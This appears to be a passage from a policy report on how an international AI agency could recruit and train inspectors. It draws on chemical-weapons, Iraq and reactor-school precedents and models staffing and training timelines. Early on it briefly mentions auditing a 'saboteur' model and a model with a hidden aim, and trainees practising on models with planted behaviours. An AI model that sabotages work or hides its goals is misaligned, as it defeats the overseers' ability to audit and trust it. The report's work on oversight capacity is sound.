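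| Investigating anomalies | Search records, rerun the model | Decide what to doubt | 60 | 40 |
| Interviewing staff | Draft questions | Interview | 40 | 40 |
| Judging the evidence | Criticise drafts | Reach a conclusion | 50 | 50 |
| Signing | Nothing | Take responsibility | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | | | **550** | **260** |

On these assumptions, the same staff could do about twice as many evaluations. Even if the first four tasks took no human time, the other four would take 135 hours, so the staff could do at most about four times as many.

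The savings are mostly in junior work. If junior staff build, run and read the tests, their hours fall from 335 to 75, while senior staff, who do everything else, save only 30 of their 215 hours. AI tools would therefore do little to relieve the shortage of people who can lead an audit. The tools also cost money. METR's $400,000 in credits for an unusually large investigation would have paid one of its researchers for about a year.

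### What beginners lose and gain

Beginners usually learn by doing the work that AI tools now do best. Someone who has read hundreds of transcripts knows what ordinary failures look like and can recognise an unusual one. An employer that gives all the reading to software saves money immediately, but may later have few people able to supervise the software. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in AI evaluation.

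The human auditor's experience probably mattered in the saboteur experiment. The auditor, Sam Bowman, plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits. He found many of the incriminating transcripts by checking those with high scores for bizarre behaviour. A beginner might have looked only at the scores for sabotage, or trusted the agent's summary.

However, the same tools can give beginners more practice than real audits do. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models, and Anthropic has released an open copy of the model with the hidden aim. A trainee could investigate one of these models, commit to an answer, and immediately compare it with the correct answer and with an agent's attempt. Petri also lets beginners test their own ideas without first building a simulated company, and its early users included MATS fellows.

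Practice cases are limited, though. The 56 models have only 14 different behaviours between them, so trainees would soon start to guess. Trainees would also learn little from these models about questioning an engineer who leaves something out.

Employers could also reserve some real work for beginners. If someone has to read a random sample of transcripts anyway, two trainees could each read it before seeing the AI judge's scores, then discuss any disagreements with a senior auditor. The second reader would add 25 hours to the 260 in the example, and the evaluation would still take about half as long as without the tools.

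## How earlier inspectorates trained their first staff

AI tools save senior auditors little time, so an international AI agency would still have to find and train staff. Governments have built inspectorates from nothing before, and the closest precedent is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that countries comply with the worldwide ban on chemical weapons. Most of its first recruits had never worked with such weapons, so it had to teach them about the weapons as well as how to inspect.

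### The first chemical weapons inspectors

The OPCW's first class started in January 1997 and trained for 20 weeks. Only a few of the 148 candidates knew anything about chemical weapons or how countries make them, according to the OPCW's *Training of Group C Inspectors* (2004), a retrospective staff note on the early courses. The organisation therefore relied heavily on the few member states that had experience with the weapons or ran programmes to protect against them. Fourteen countries hosted parts of the course.

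The training had three stages: a seven-week foundation course for everyone, specialist courses in each candidate's own field, and trial inspections. The planners refused to exempt anyone from any part, however well qualified. According to OPCW's *Index of Official Documents of the Preparatory Commission*, which summarises the planning papers, this was to build team spirit, mix people of different nationalities and professions, and watch candidates long enough to pick out future team leaders.

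About a fifth of the trainees apparently went to work without having done a trial inspection, the last stage of training. OPCW's *Recruitment of Inspector Trainees for Training Group B1* (1997) records that 32 left after the specialist courses to prepare for inspections in the United States that June. It gives the size of the class as 146 rather than 148.

The OPCW eventually hired 122 inspectors and four inspection assistants from this class, or about 85% of the trainees. Nationality may explain part of the shortfall, because the treaty allows only citizens of member states to be inspectors, and 25 of the trainees came from countries that had not ratified it by May 1997.

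A second class began in January 1998, by which time the OPCW had carried out 134 inspections in 22 countries, roughly 18 a month since June. The OPCW chose 79 people (82 according to the 2004 note) from up to 1,500 applicants, or about one in 19, which is nearly as selective as the MATS fellowship is now. The two classes trained about 230 people in under 17 months. If the second class yielded inspectors at the same rate as the first, the two supplied about 195 of the 211 inspectors that the OPCW expected to need.

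### Four years of preparation

The 20 weeks leave out most of the work. SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from a Swedish peace research institute, dates the start of negotiations to 1968 and the final agreement to September 1992. A Preparatory Commission then had to set up the OPCW before the treaty came into force, and it started on training almost at once:

| Date | Step |
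|---|---|
| January 1993 | Countries begin to sign the treaty |
| April 1993 | Several governments propose training schemes |
| December 1993 | The commission adopts the three stages and assumes a first class in August 1994 |
| 1994 | Planners write the content of each stage |
| March 1995 | Screeners have found that 49% of 1,413 applicants lack the basic requirements |
| September 1996 | The commission changes the start date twice |
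| January 1997 | The first class begins |
| April 1997 | The treaty comes into force |
| June 1997 | Inspections begin |

Just over four years passed between the first training proposals and the first inspections. Much of that time was spent waiting for the treaty to come into force, which could happen only 180 days after the 65th country ratified it. Nobody knew the date until Hungary became the 65th on October 31, 1996. The commission opened its first class 73 days later. It could hardly have started so soon without a finished syllabus and a pool of screened applicants, although it was still circulating agreements with host countries in May, when the course was nearly over.

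Without the wait, the preparation, including the course, seems likely to have taken two to three years. If the class had started in August 1994, the first trainees would have finished around the end of that year, two years after the treaty opened for signature. That plan was probably too optimistic, because in August 1994 the commission still lacked places for the specialist courses and the trial inspections, and it was still short of them the following March. It also had trouble with money, since nearly half its members had not paid their 1993 contributions by the middle of 1994.

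### Why the 2004 course took only seven weeks

By 2004 the OPCW needed about 40 new inspectors, and it trained the first 20 of them in seven weeks, compared with 20 weeks in 1997. The shorter course depended on having an inspectorate already, so a new AI inspectorate probably couldn't train its first staff as quickly.

The OPCW had planned a training course of 10 to 14 weeks, with up to four of them spent on practical training in member states. Its budget could not cover that, so it cut the course to seven weeks, held nearly all of it at headquarters, and had its own staff teach on top of their normal duties. The recruits spent four weeks on general subjects such as the treaty, the chemistry of the weapons and the procedures for each kind of inspection. They then had three days of safety training, which they needed to enter American sites where chemical weapons were being destroyed, followed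 by five days of field exercises and six in their own specialism. The last four days, on treating casualties and running communications, took place at Porton Down, a British defence laboratory.

The course lasted about 35 working days and took 570 staff-days to prepare, or 28.5 for each trainee. About 100 staff contributed. Each trainee received 5,000 pages of material, about 140 for every working day, and according to the note had to study much of it in their spare time.

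According to the OPCW, the shorter course was workable because new inspectors could join teams with highly experienced colleagues. Recruits in 1997 had no such colleagues. The OPCW also put off training for its hardest assignments, such as investigating an alleged chemical attack, until the recruits had gained some experience.

The OPCW also employed its 2004 recruits from their first day, on three-year contracts, whereas the 1997 trainees were candidates who might not get a job. Hiring first saved it a return journey and a daily allowance for each trainee. But all 20 of the 2004 recruits passed, and an agency can less easily turn away weak trainees once it has signed their contracts. A new inspectorate with no record of which recruits do well would probably gain from training candidates before hiring them, even though this costs more.

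The 2005 course was much the same, with 18 trainees over eight weeks. It brought the total number of inspectors to 173, according to the OPCW (2005).

### The seven-year limit

The OPCW calls itself a non-career organisation, and most of its professional staff may serve for only seven years. The limit opens posts to people from more countries, which matters to governments with few nationals on the staff. But it also means that the organisation keeps losing experienced people. An inspectorate of 173 people with a seven-year limit has to replace about 25 a year even if nobody leaves early.

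The departures also come in waves, because people who join together reach the limit together. In 2023, 35 inspectors reached it, 21 of them team leaders, according to OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). The junior inspectors who might have replaced them had less practice than usual, because the pandemic had reduced the number of inspections.

Member states have loosened the rule several times. Since 2014 the OPCW has been able to rehire former inspectors when it can find no other qualified candidate. They can now return for up to three years and fill no more than a fifth of inspector posts. In 2023 some governments blocked a proposal to rehire other former staff because they feared it would further disadvantage under-represented regions (OPCW, *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy*, 2023). Member states agreed instead to let the director-general extend up to ten contracts.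 The OPCW later allowed former staff to fill as many as 20 posts for a second seven years, normally after a break of at least three (OPCW, 2025).

An agency that started with one large class could avoid the worst of this by giving its first recruits contracts of different lengths. It would still need money to deploy them. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution, and that its director-general told staff operations would pause in December.

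### Inspectors for Iraq

The UN inspectors sent to Iraq in 1991 had no time for a 20-week course. In April, after the Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles and see that they were destroyed. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear sites, and its first team arrived in Iraq about six weeks later. UNSCOM's first team followed in June.

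#### Borrowed experts

UNSCOM could move this fast because governments lent it people who already knew the weapons. Most of its staff, in Iraq and in New York, received no UN salary, according to *Fifth General Training Course for future UNMOVIC Inspectors* (Blix, 2002), a lecture by the diplomat who led UNSCOM's successor. The UN covered their travel and daily expenses in Iraq, and their governments paid the rest.

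Blix told the trainees that UNSCOM, with its borrowed experts, had probably brought about the destruction of more weapons of mass destruction than the Gulf War had. But inspectors paid by their governments answer to those governments as well as to the inspectorate. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work in Iraq to eavesdrop on the country's leaders, which seemed to confirm what Iraq had been alleging for years. The inspectors had already withdrawn in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let them back.

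The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which Blix led. Its staff had UN contracts that barred them from taking instructions from any government. Governments could still give UNMOVIC intelligence, but Blix insisted on "one-way traffic", with nothing going back. UNMOVIC had its own income, 0.8% of the revenue from the oil that Iraq sold under UN supervision.

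#### A month of training and a roster

UNMOVIC could not enter Iraq, so it trained people while it waited. Its first month-long course began in July 2000, seven months after the Security Council created UNMOVIC. *Arms Inspectors Ready for Business* (Devenport, 2000) reports that 44 people took part. UNMOVIC hired half of them and put the other half on standby. The standby group was the start of its roster of trained people who kept their ordinary jobs until UNMOVIC called them.

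| Date | Professional staff at headquarters | People on the roster |
|---|---|---|
| End of November 2000 | 43 | 23 |
| Mid-2001 | Not given | 178 |
| End of November 2001 | 46 | 180 |
| Spring 2002 | Not given | About 230 |
| End of November 2002 | 73 | 267 |

The figures come from UNMOVIC's reports to the Security Council, the earliest from its *Third quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2000). According to that report, UNMOVIC expected to add 49 of the 58 people on the second course to its roster. UNMOVIC reported 59 participants from 24 countries on the fourth course, in Canada, and 54 on the fifth. Attendance overstates the growth of the roster because some participants were, or became, headquarters staff.

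A month was enough because the trainees, like the IAEA's recruits, were already specialists. In *The UNMOVIC Mission*, the opening lecture of the sixth course, Blix (2002) told them they were all professionals in biology, chemistry or missiles, and that UNMOVIC wanted to teach them a few more things. These were the UN's legal framework, inspection techniques, the record of Iraq's weapons programmes, and the country's history, culture and religion.

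Blix spent much of both lectures on conduct and evidence. He said inspectors should explain clearly what they wanted, since few people in the room would be speaking their first language. They should be "friendly – but not cozy". If Iraqi officials refused them entry, they should argue, protest, film and report, but never shout or use force. They should treat Iraq's declarations as claims to check. Blix also rejected the idea that inspectors who found no weapons had to conclude there were none. Iraq had once declared that it had never put biological agents into weapons, and if the burden of proof had been on the inspectors, they would have had to accept this until they could disprove it.

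The preparation helped UNMOVIC deploy quickly in November 2002. Iraq accepted a new Security Council resolution on November 13, the first team arrived on November 25, and inspections were due to begin two days later, according to UNMOVIC's *Eleventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002). UNMOVIC planned to have about 100 inspectors in the country by the end of December, less than 40 percent of the people on its roster.

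The 11 experts on the first team all came from headquarters, and people from the roster followed. UNMOVIC thus relied on permanent staff to start quickly and on the roster to add numbers. Roster members also needed further training, and UNMOVIC (2002) reported that more than 80 of them had taken specialised courses by May 2002. The future chief inspectors came from headquarters, where UNMOVIC could train them continuously.

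The inspectors left Iraq in March 2003, shortly before the American-led invasion. UNMOVIC's roster eventually reached 350 experts from more than 50 countries, according to UN News' *Iraq*, a summary of its final report. But after the war the Security Council took years to decide what to do with UNMOVIC, and its advisers worried about the resignations of expert staff, according to an earlier UN News story.

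### The American reactor schools

The OPCW and UNMOVIC could recruit from established professions. In the late 1940s, the United States had a problem more like the one AI evaluation has now. It wanted engineers who could design nuclear reactors, but hardly any university could teach the subject. Much of the knowledge was secret, and most of the people who had it worked in government laboratories.

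The government therefore taught reactor engineering inside a laboratory. The Oak Ridge School of Reactor Technology opened in Tennessee in 1950 and gave recent graduates and working engineers a course of about a year. Many came from companies, the armed forces or government agencies, which expected them back. Laboratory researchers did much of the teaching, and students ended the year working in teams on a reactor design. Some of the field's first textbooks drew on the school's lectures, and universities could then use them.

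Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, opened a second school in 1955 as part of President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. It trained engineers and scientists from other countries, using only unclassified material. Universities also built their own reactors and departments, starting with a reactor at North Carolina State in 1953. By the mid-1960s the Oak Ridge school had closed because universities could provide the same training.

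These schools trained designers, not inspectors, and a large government programme supported them. But they are still good evidence that a laboratory can teach a field before universities do, if it can spare researchers to teach.

### What carries over to AI

These courses were longer when recruits had more to learn. Weapons specialists needed a month to become inspectors in Iraq, people from related professions needed 20 weeks at the OPCW, and engineers new to reactors needed about a year. The pattern comes from very few cases, but it plausibly applies to AI too. Someone who already evaluates models at METR or Britain's AI Security Institute might need only a month of training in law, evidence and conduct, while a software engineer who has never tested a model would need a course closer to the OPCW's.

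The OPCW's three stages would also suit AI inspectors, who need a shared foundation, a specialism and practice on real systems. Practice would probably be the hardest to arrange. The OPCW struggled to find enough places for its specialist courses and trial inspections even though governments offered sites, whereas an AI agency would need companies to give trainees access to their laboratories and most capable models. Trainees could do some of their practice on models with planted flaws instead.

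AI companies that helped train inspectors would be teaching the people who later inspect them. The OPCW accepted a similar conflict of interest when Russia, which held a vast stockpile of chemical weapons, taught future inspectors of that stockpile about destroying such weapons. This was tolerable partly because the candidates also learned from many other countries. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an AI agency would find it harder to keep one company's view of what matters out of the syllabus. It could have national institutes write the courses and use the companies mainly as places to practise.

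The biggest difference is that AI inspectors would have no agreed standard to apply, though a school could teach them the methods available now. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals of particular concern, sets different controls for each list, and specifies how inspections work. Negotiators had spent more than two decades on the treaty, so the OPCW's teachers knew what their students would have to verify.

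A standard can also be too narrow. Until 1991 the IAEA mostly checked the nuclear material that countries declared, and it failed to discover a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which had accepted such inspections. Better training would not have solved this, because the rules directed inspectors to declared material. AI inspectors who could examine only the models that companies declared could miss undeclared models in the same way.

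A roster like UNMOVIC's is cheap and quick to call up, but an AI roster would need retraining every year because the field changes faster. Someone who took UNMOVIC's course in the summer of 2000 could still use most of it in Iraq at the end of 2002, because nerve agents had not changed and the inspectors' own records of Iraq stopped in 1998. An AI evaluator who spent those 28 months in another job would return to several new generations of models. An AI inspectorate would probably also need a larger permanent staff alongside its roster than the 73 people UNMOVIC had.

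The early start is easier to copy. Switzerland set up a national group of experts on training future chemical inspectors in 1990, two years before negotiators agreed on the treaty. Governments could likewise write a syllabus for AI inspectors, screen applicants and arrange places to practise before they agree on any treaty. Some of this work might go to waste. UNMOVIC trained people for more than two years without knowing whether Iraq would let them in, and when it did, they had less than four months there.

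## How quickly an international AI agency could train an inspectorate

No government has agreed to create an international AI agency, so nobody knows exactly what its inspectors would do. But several detailed proposals overlap enough to list the jobs, estimate the staff and work out roughly how long training would take. On the assumptions below, an agency would take three and a half years to recruit and train 160 inspectors if it could borrow 20 experienced supervisors, and a year and a half if it could borrow 63.

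### What the proposals ask inspectors to do

Arms control treaties have mostly let countries inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the countries' own officials did the inspecting in 95% of the mechanisms. In treaties among many countries, an international body did it in 47%. Mutual visits are harder to arrange among a hundred governments than between two, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore want a new inspectorate for AI instead of giving the IAEA the extra work.

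International bodies also carry out many of the checks prompted by suspicion, known as challenge verifications. In *Who Watches*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that such bodies were responsible for 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the same data, although they had only 21% of all the mechanisms. Thirteen cases are few, but the pattern makes sense, since a suspected country has more reason to admit a neutral inspector than one from a rival. Chennery and colleagues would start with governments overseeing AI laboratories under bilateral agreements and build the international inspectorate over the longer term. The agency could then recruit inspectors with experience in national teams.

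The most detailed plan is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and create an International Superintelligence Agency to enforce the ban. Countries would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into declared facilities. A group counts as large if it is more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

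The agency's staff would continuously monitor what those chips were doing, review the code for medium-sized training runs, interview researchers and work as auditors inside high-risk organisations. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the agency calling a challenge inspection. The agency could carry out up to 20 such inspections a year in each country.

Miles Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* describes a less restrictive agency than MIRI's. Brundage's inspectors would check that chips don't go missing from the largest data centres and that nobody carries a model's weights out on a memory stick. They would also audit the AI systems there against common safety and security standards. This agency would need many people who can evaluate frontier models. MIRI's would need fewer, because its treaty would stop companies from training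 new ones, but it would need more people to count chips and read training code.

Much of an inspectorate's work happens at a desk. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. One is the physical inventory listing, an itemised list of all the nuclear material at a site, which the IAEA compares with its own measurements. For a data centre, the list would cover chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Somebody would then have to check it against sales records, shipping data and what inspectors saw on their visits.

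Britain's plan is much vaguer, but a government backs it. On November 30, 2026, Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Under one of the compact's four principles, independent experts could check whether developers are managing the risks of their models. The announcement does not say who would employ the experts or what would happen if a developer refused them entry.

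### Five kinds of inspector

These proposals imply five main jobs:

| Job | Main tasks | Where recruits could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluator | Test models; judge a developer's own tests; read training code | Evaluation bodies, AI companies, courses such as ARENA |
| Data-centre inspector | Count chips; install and check cameras; look for hidden equipment | Data-centre engineering, IAEA inspection |
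| Security specialist | Check who can reach model weights; look for tampering | Computer security |
| Records examiner | Compare inventories, purchases, power use and training logs | Forensic accounting, IT audit, customs |
| Team leader | Negotiate access; weigh the evidence; sign the report | Experienced auditors and weapons inspectors |

Data-centre inspection can probably borrow the most from existing practice. IAEA inspectors compare a nuclear plant with its design, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests doing the same at data centres to rule out hidden rooms full of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also proposes joint monitoring of every entrance, so that nobody can take chips in or out unnoticed, and estimates that this could be ready in under two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes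 physical inspection as already possible, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

An agency could try to solve that problem by stationing people at each site, as the United States did under a 1987 missile treaty. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, thirty American inspectors lived beside one Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. At thirty people per site, 40 data centres would need 1,200 resident inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would instead rely mainly on remote monitoring, using data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the most important facilities routinely, and others when something looked wrong or a government asked.

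### How many inspectors the agency would need

The number of inspectors the agency needs is the inspector-days of work in a year divided by the days each inspector can spend on that work. In the workload assumed here, the agency reviews 20 developers four times a year, with six people working for 30 days each time, which comes to 14,400 inspector-days. It also visits 40 data centres four times a year, with four people working for 10 days each time, which adds 6,400. The total is 20,800 inspector-days.

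The agency needs 160 inspectors if each can spend 130 of about 220 working days a year on this work. The remaining 90 days are for training, preparation, supervision and administration.

The IAEA's experience suggests that 130 days may be too many. According to an IAEA vacancy notice, applicants should expect about 100 days of official travel a year. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that IAEA inspectors spent just over 14,000 days at nuclear sites in 2023. The IAEA says it employs around 385 designated inspectors, so the average is only about 36 days each. But some of the 385 probably travel little, and the 36 days exclude analysis at headquarters, whereas the 30 days for an AI review include it. 100 days seems a reasonable lower estimate.

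The other assumptions matter as much:

| Change to the assumptions | Inspector-days a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,800 | 160 |
| Each inspector works 100 days instead of 130 | 20,800 | 208 |
| 100 data centres instead of 40 | 30,400 | 234 |
| Data-centre visits take 3 days instead of 10 | 16,320 | 126 |
| 40 challenge inspections added, each with 8 people for 10 days | 24,000 | 185 |
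| AI tools halve the work of reviewing developers | 13,600 | 105 |

Visits could be shorter if inspectors only had to confirm that remote monitoring was working. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that they could check a few randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering. The work would grow faster than the number of data centres covered, because smaller sites are harder to find. Brundage thinks it may be very feasible to track the ten largest data centres but much harder to track the top 100.

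#### Comparison with other industries

The estimate of 160 falls within the range for regulators that audit risky industries. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine audit regimes, eight in the United States and one in the EU. For seven of them, they compared the number of public staff who do or oversee audits, and scaled it to the size of the American AI industry, which they put at $25 billion:

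| Audit regime | Public staff | Staff if scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Securities ratings | 30 | Under 30 |
| Telecoms devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 |

The numbers are low where private firms do the audits and the public body only supervises them, as in accounting. Stein and colleagues think that public staff should do the most sensitive tests of AI models, and conclude that a jurisdiction like the United States would need hundreds of people. They call the figures rough. The estimate in the top row is the least reliable, because it multiplies a unit of about 40 people by more than thirty. The AI industry has grown a great deal since 2024, so the same method would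 give higher numbers now.

Stein and colleagues also asked eleven experts from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits how much work it takes to audit one model. They estimated that, for the next few years, each of four kinds of demanding test, such as expert attempts to draw out dangerous abilities, would need 10 to 100 people for a month. Even at the low end, the four tests together would take 40 person-months, or about 800 working days. The four reviews of one developer in the illustration take 720 days in total. An agency with 160 inspectors could therefore do roughly one thorough audit of each developer a year, or four partial ones.

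#### How the jobs divide

Suppose each team that reviews a developer has three model evaluators, a security specialist, a records examiner and a leader, and each data-centre team has two data-centre inspectors, a records examiner and a leader. The last column of the table shows how many supervisors the agency would need to train everyone at once, if each supervisor takes three trainees and 85% of trainees become inspectors.

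| Job | Inspector-days a year | Inspectors | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluator | 7,200 | 55 | 22 |
| Data-centre inspector | 3,200 | 25 | 10 |
| Security specialist | 2,400 | 18 | 7 |
| Records examiner | 4,000 | 31 | 12 |
| Team leader | 4,000 | 31 | 12 |
| **Total** | **20,800** | **160** | **63** |

Only about a third of the inspectors would have to evaluate models, a skill that perhaps 230 people a year now learn worldwide. The 31 team leaders may be harder to find, and most would need long experience of inspection or audit in another field before joining.

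### How long training would take

The calculation uses five assumptions:

- Recruitment takes six months.
- Training takes twelve months. The IAEA trains and tests new inspectors for five or six months, supervises their first assignments and gives them a mentor for their first year.
- Each experienced supervisor takes three trainees.
- The yield is 85%, as in the first class of chemical weapons inspectors.
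- The agency loses 14% of its inspectors a year, which is what a seven-year limit on service would cause even if nobody left early.

In the fast case, governments and evaluation bodies lend the agency 63 supervisors. The supervisors train a single cohort of 189 people, and 160 of them are ready to work 18 months after recruitment begins. By comparison, the IAEA hires 15 to 25 inspectors a year.

The slower case starts with 20 supervisors, who can train 60 people. At month 18, 51 of these become inspectors. A third of them, 17, join the original 20 as supervisors, and together they train 111 more people. By month 30, the agency has lost seven of its first 51 inspectors and gained 94, so it has about 138. It needs only one more small cohort to reach 160 by month 42. The agency recruits each later cohort while the previous one is still training, so the six months of recruitment delay only the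 first.

The count at month 18 slightly overstates the agency's capacity. If supervising takes half of each supervisor's time, the 51 inspectors do the work of about 42 full-time inspectors.

#### Which assumptions matter

The table changes one assumption at a time in the slower case:

| Change | Inspectors at month 18 | Inspectors at month 30 | Month the agency has enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (20 supervisors) | 51 | 138 | 42 |
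| 10 supervisors | 26 | 69 | 54 |
| 24 supervisors | 61 | 160 | 30 |
| Two trainees per supervisor | 34 | 83 | 54 |
| Four trainees per supervisor | 68 | 160 | 30 |
| 70% yield | 42 | 108 | 42 |
| 25% yearly loss | 51 | 133 | 42 |
| No graduates supervise | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Graduates work for a year before supervising | 51 | 95 | 42 |
| Borrowed supervisors leave at month 18 | 51 | 87 | 54 |
| Six-month training | 142 | 160 | 24 |
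| Twelve-month recruitment | 0 | 47 | 48 |
| AI tools reduce the need to 105 inspectors | 51 | 105 | 30 |

The number of supervisors matters most. Four more at the start would bring the date forward by a year, and losing all 20 after the first cohort would delay it by a year. An agency should therefore negotiate loans of at least two and a half years, even if that means borrowing fewer people.

It seems rash to let people supervise beginners as soon as they finish their own training. Making them work for a year first would probably improve the teaching. The agency would then have only 95 inspectors at month 30, but it would still reach 160 at month 42.

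Staff losses have little effect early on because few inspectors have joined, but they matter more once the agency is fully staffed. If 14% of its 160 inspectors left each year, the agency would have to replace about 22 people annually, which would take 26 trainees and nine supervisors. This is close to the number the IAEA hires each year.

Shortening the training to six months would save a year and a half, the largest gain in the table. The OPCW's 20-week course suggests that this may be possible, although its teachers had a settled standard to work from. Six months might be enough for records examiners and data-centre inspectors, whose methods are better established, while model evaluators could still train for the full year.

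Automation would help only to a limited extent, because software cannot make the data-centre visits, which alone take 49 inspectors. If AI tools halved the work of reviewing developers, the agency would need 105 inspectors and would have them by month 30. If the tools cut that work to a quarter, it would need 77 but would still have only 51 at month 18. Brundage expects AI auditors to help more as AI grows more capable, but says nobody knows for which risks an agency could rely on them.

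#### Could an agency borrow enough supervisors?

In the fast case, only 22 of the 63 instructors would teach model evaluation, so they wouldn't all have to be experts in frontier AI. Sixty-three such experts would look like too many to find, since METR's whole staff is little more than half that number. The other 41 instructors could come from security firms, national audit offices, data-centre operators and existing weapons inspectorates, which together have thousands of experienced people.

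Twenty-two evaluators would still be a large request. If Britain's institute lent eight, it would lose about a twelfth of its technical staff, and the other 14 would have to come from smaller bodies and AI companies. In the slower case, the same proportions require only seven evaluators among the 20 supervisors. An agency could probably find them within a few months if the leading governments wanted it to exist.

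The agency could also train for the jobs in a different order. In the slower case, the 51 inspectors ready at month 18 would be just enough for the data-centre visits if the agency trained them all for that work. It could then begin to review developers as model evaluators finished training. However, the politics may favour the opposite order. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* puts trial inspections of data centres in the last of its five phases, after governments have agreed on common safeguards and begun less intrusive monitoring. It points out that Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control for years.

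### Nationality, vetting and the right to refuse

The figures so far assume that the agency can hire the best applicants and send them anywhere. But member states would want their own citizens on the staff, and some would object to inspectors from other states. The IAEA's inspectors come from around 80 countries.

Balancing nationalities can slow hiring. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites reporting that the European Commission's AI Office has struggled to fill posts, including senior ones, partly because of slow procedures and pressure to balance hires across member states. In the model, delay does more harm than a weaker intake. The agency would still reach 160 inspectors at month 42 if a wider choice of nationalities reduced the yield to 70%, but only at month 48 if arguments over nationality added six months to the first recruitment. Governments could limit the delay by agreeing on national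 shares before the agency advertises jobs, and by letting it fill a post from the general list when a country has no qualified candidate.

Brundage considers a highly international staff part of what would make an agency's findings credible. Such a staff would also make it easier to send a country a team without anyone from a rival power, which the country would more readily admit. But experienced evaluators are concentrated in a few countries, especially the United States and Britain. The first supervisors would come mainly from those countries, and the agency would have to train people from elsewhere before it could balance its senior posts by nationality.

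Governments would want to vet inspectors who see model weights or unpublished methods. Stein and colleagues recommend security clearances for anyone who tests the internals of highly capable models. One country may give little weight to another's clearance, so the agency would need its own checks, and each check could involve several governments. Trainees could study public material while they wait. If vetting took a year and had to finish before training began, it would cause the same delay as a twelve-month recruitment.

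Some countries may refuse even a trained and vetted inspector. The IAEA's Board of Governors has to approve each inspector, and countries can refuse individuals. Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, and the Board asked it to reverse the decision (IAEA, 2025). Under MIRI's treaty, both the country under inspection and the country that requested the inspection would have to approve the team. If each rejected a fifth of the staff, and their objections were unrelated, 64% would remain. An agency with 160 inspectors could then choose from about 102, including 20 of its 31 leaders.

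A treaty could reduce this problem by making countries state their objections to inspectors in advance. Under MIRI's draft, the agency would keep lists of approved inspectors, so that a dispute over names does not use up the 24 hours before a challenge inspection. The treaty could also limit how many people each country may reject, so that no country could keep out everyone with real expertise.

The IAEA moves inspectors between divisions to broaden their experience and keep them impartial. Rotation would be more awkward in AI because an inspector who moved from one company to its competitor would know the first company's valuable secrets, and with only 20 developers, most moves would be to a competitor. Inspectors could instead rotate between developers and data centres, or wait some months before reviewing a competitor.

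### Places to practise

A shortage of places to practise may limit the size of the first cohort more than a lack of classrooms or money. Under the assumptions above, a cohort of 60 spends its last six months on supervised inspections. With four trainees in each team of six, the cohort fills 15 teams. If each team does three practice reviews, companies have to host 45, more than the 40 that the full inspectorate would carry out in six months.

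Much of this practice could happen outside the companies. Stein and colleagues recommend that auditors develop their tests on models anyone can download and then use them on closed models. Trainees could examine the downloadable models fully without seeing a company's secrets. Models with planted flaws would give them cases with known answers. A cohort could do two of its three practice reviews this way and would then need only 15 visits to companies.

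Trainees would still need those visits to practise dealing with a company's staff, but companies may resist. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. A company that already lets a national institute test its models might accept a few trainees in that institute's team, since the institute would be responsible for them.

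Data centres are easier to practise in. Universities and governments own clusters that hold few commercial secrets, and trainees can use older equipment to learn how to count chips, read power meters and look for tampering. An instructor could also remove some chips from a rack or change an inventory to see whether the team notices.

### What could be ready before a treaty

Some of the proposals leave no time for training after a treaty begins. MIRI's proposal gives countries 120 days to declare their chips, and the agency would have to observe the chips being moved. An agency that needed 18 months to prepare its first inspectors would have to start recruiting 14 months before the treaty came into force to meet that deadline. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a related draft built around the United States and China, is even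 faster. Staff would go to the largest data centres on the first day, and monitoring would cover all groups of more than about 1,000 H100-equivalent chips by the tenth. Under this draft, governments would therefore train staff beforehand.

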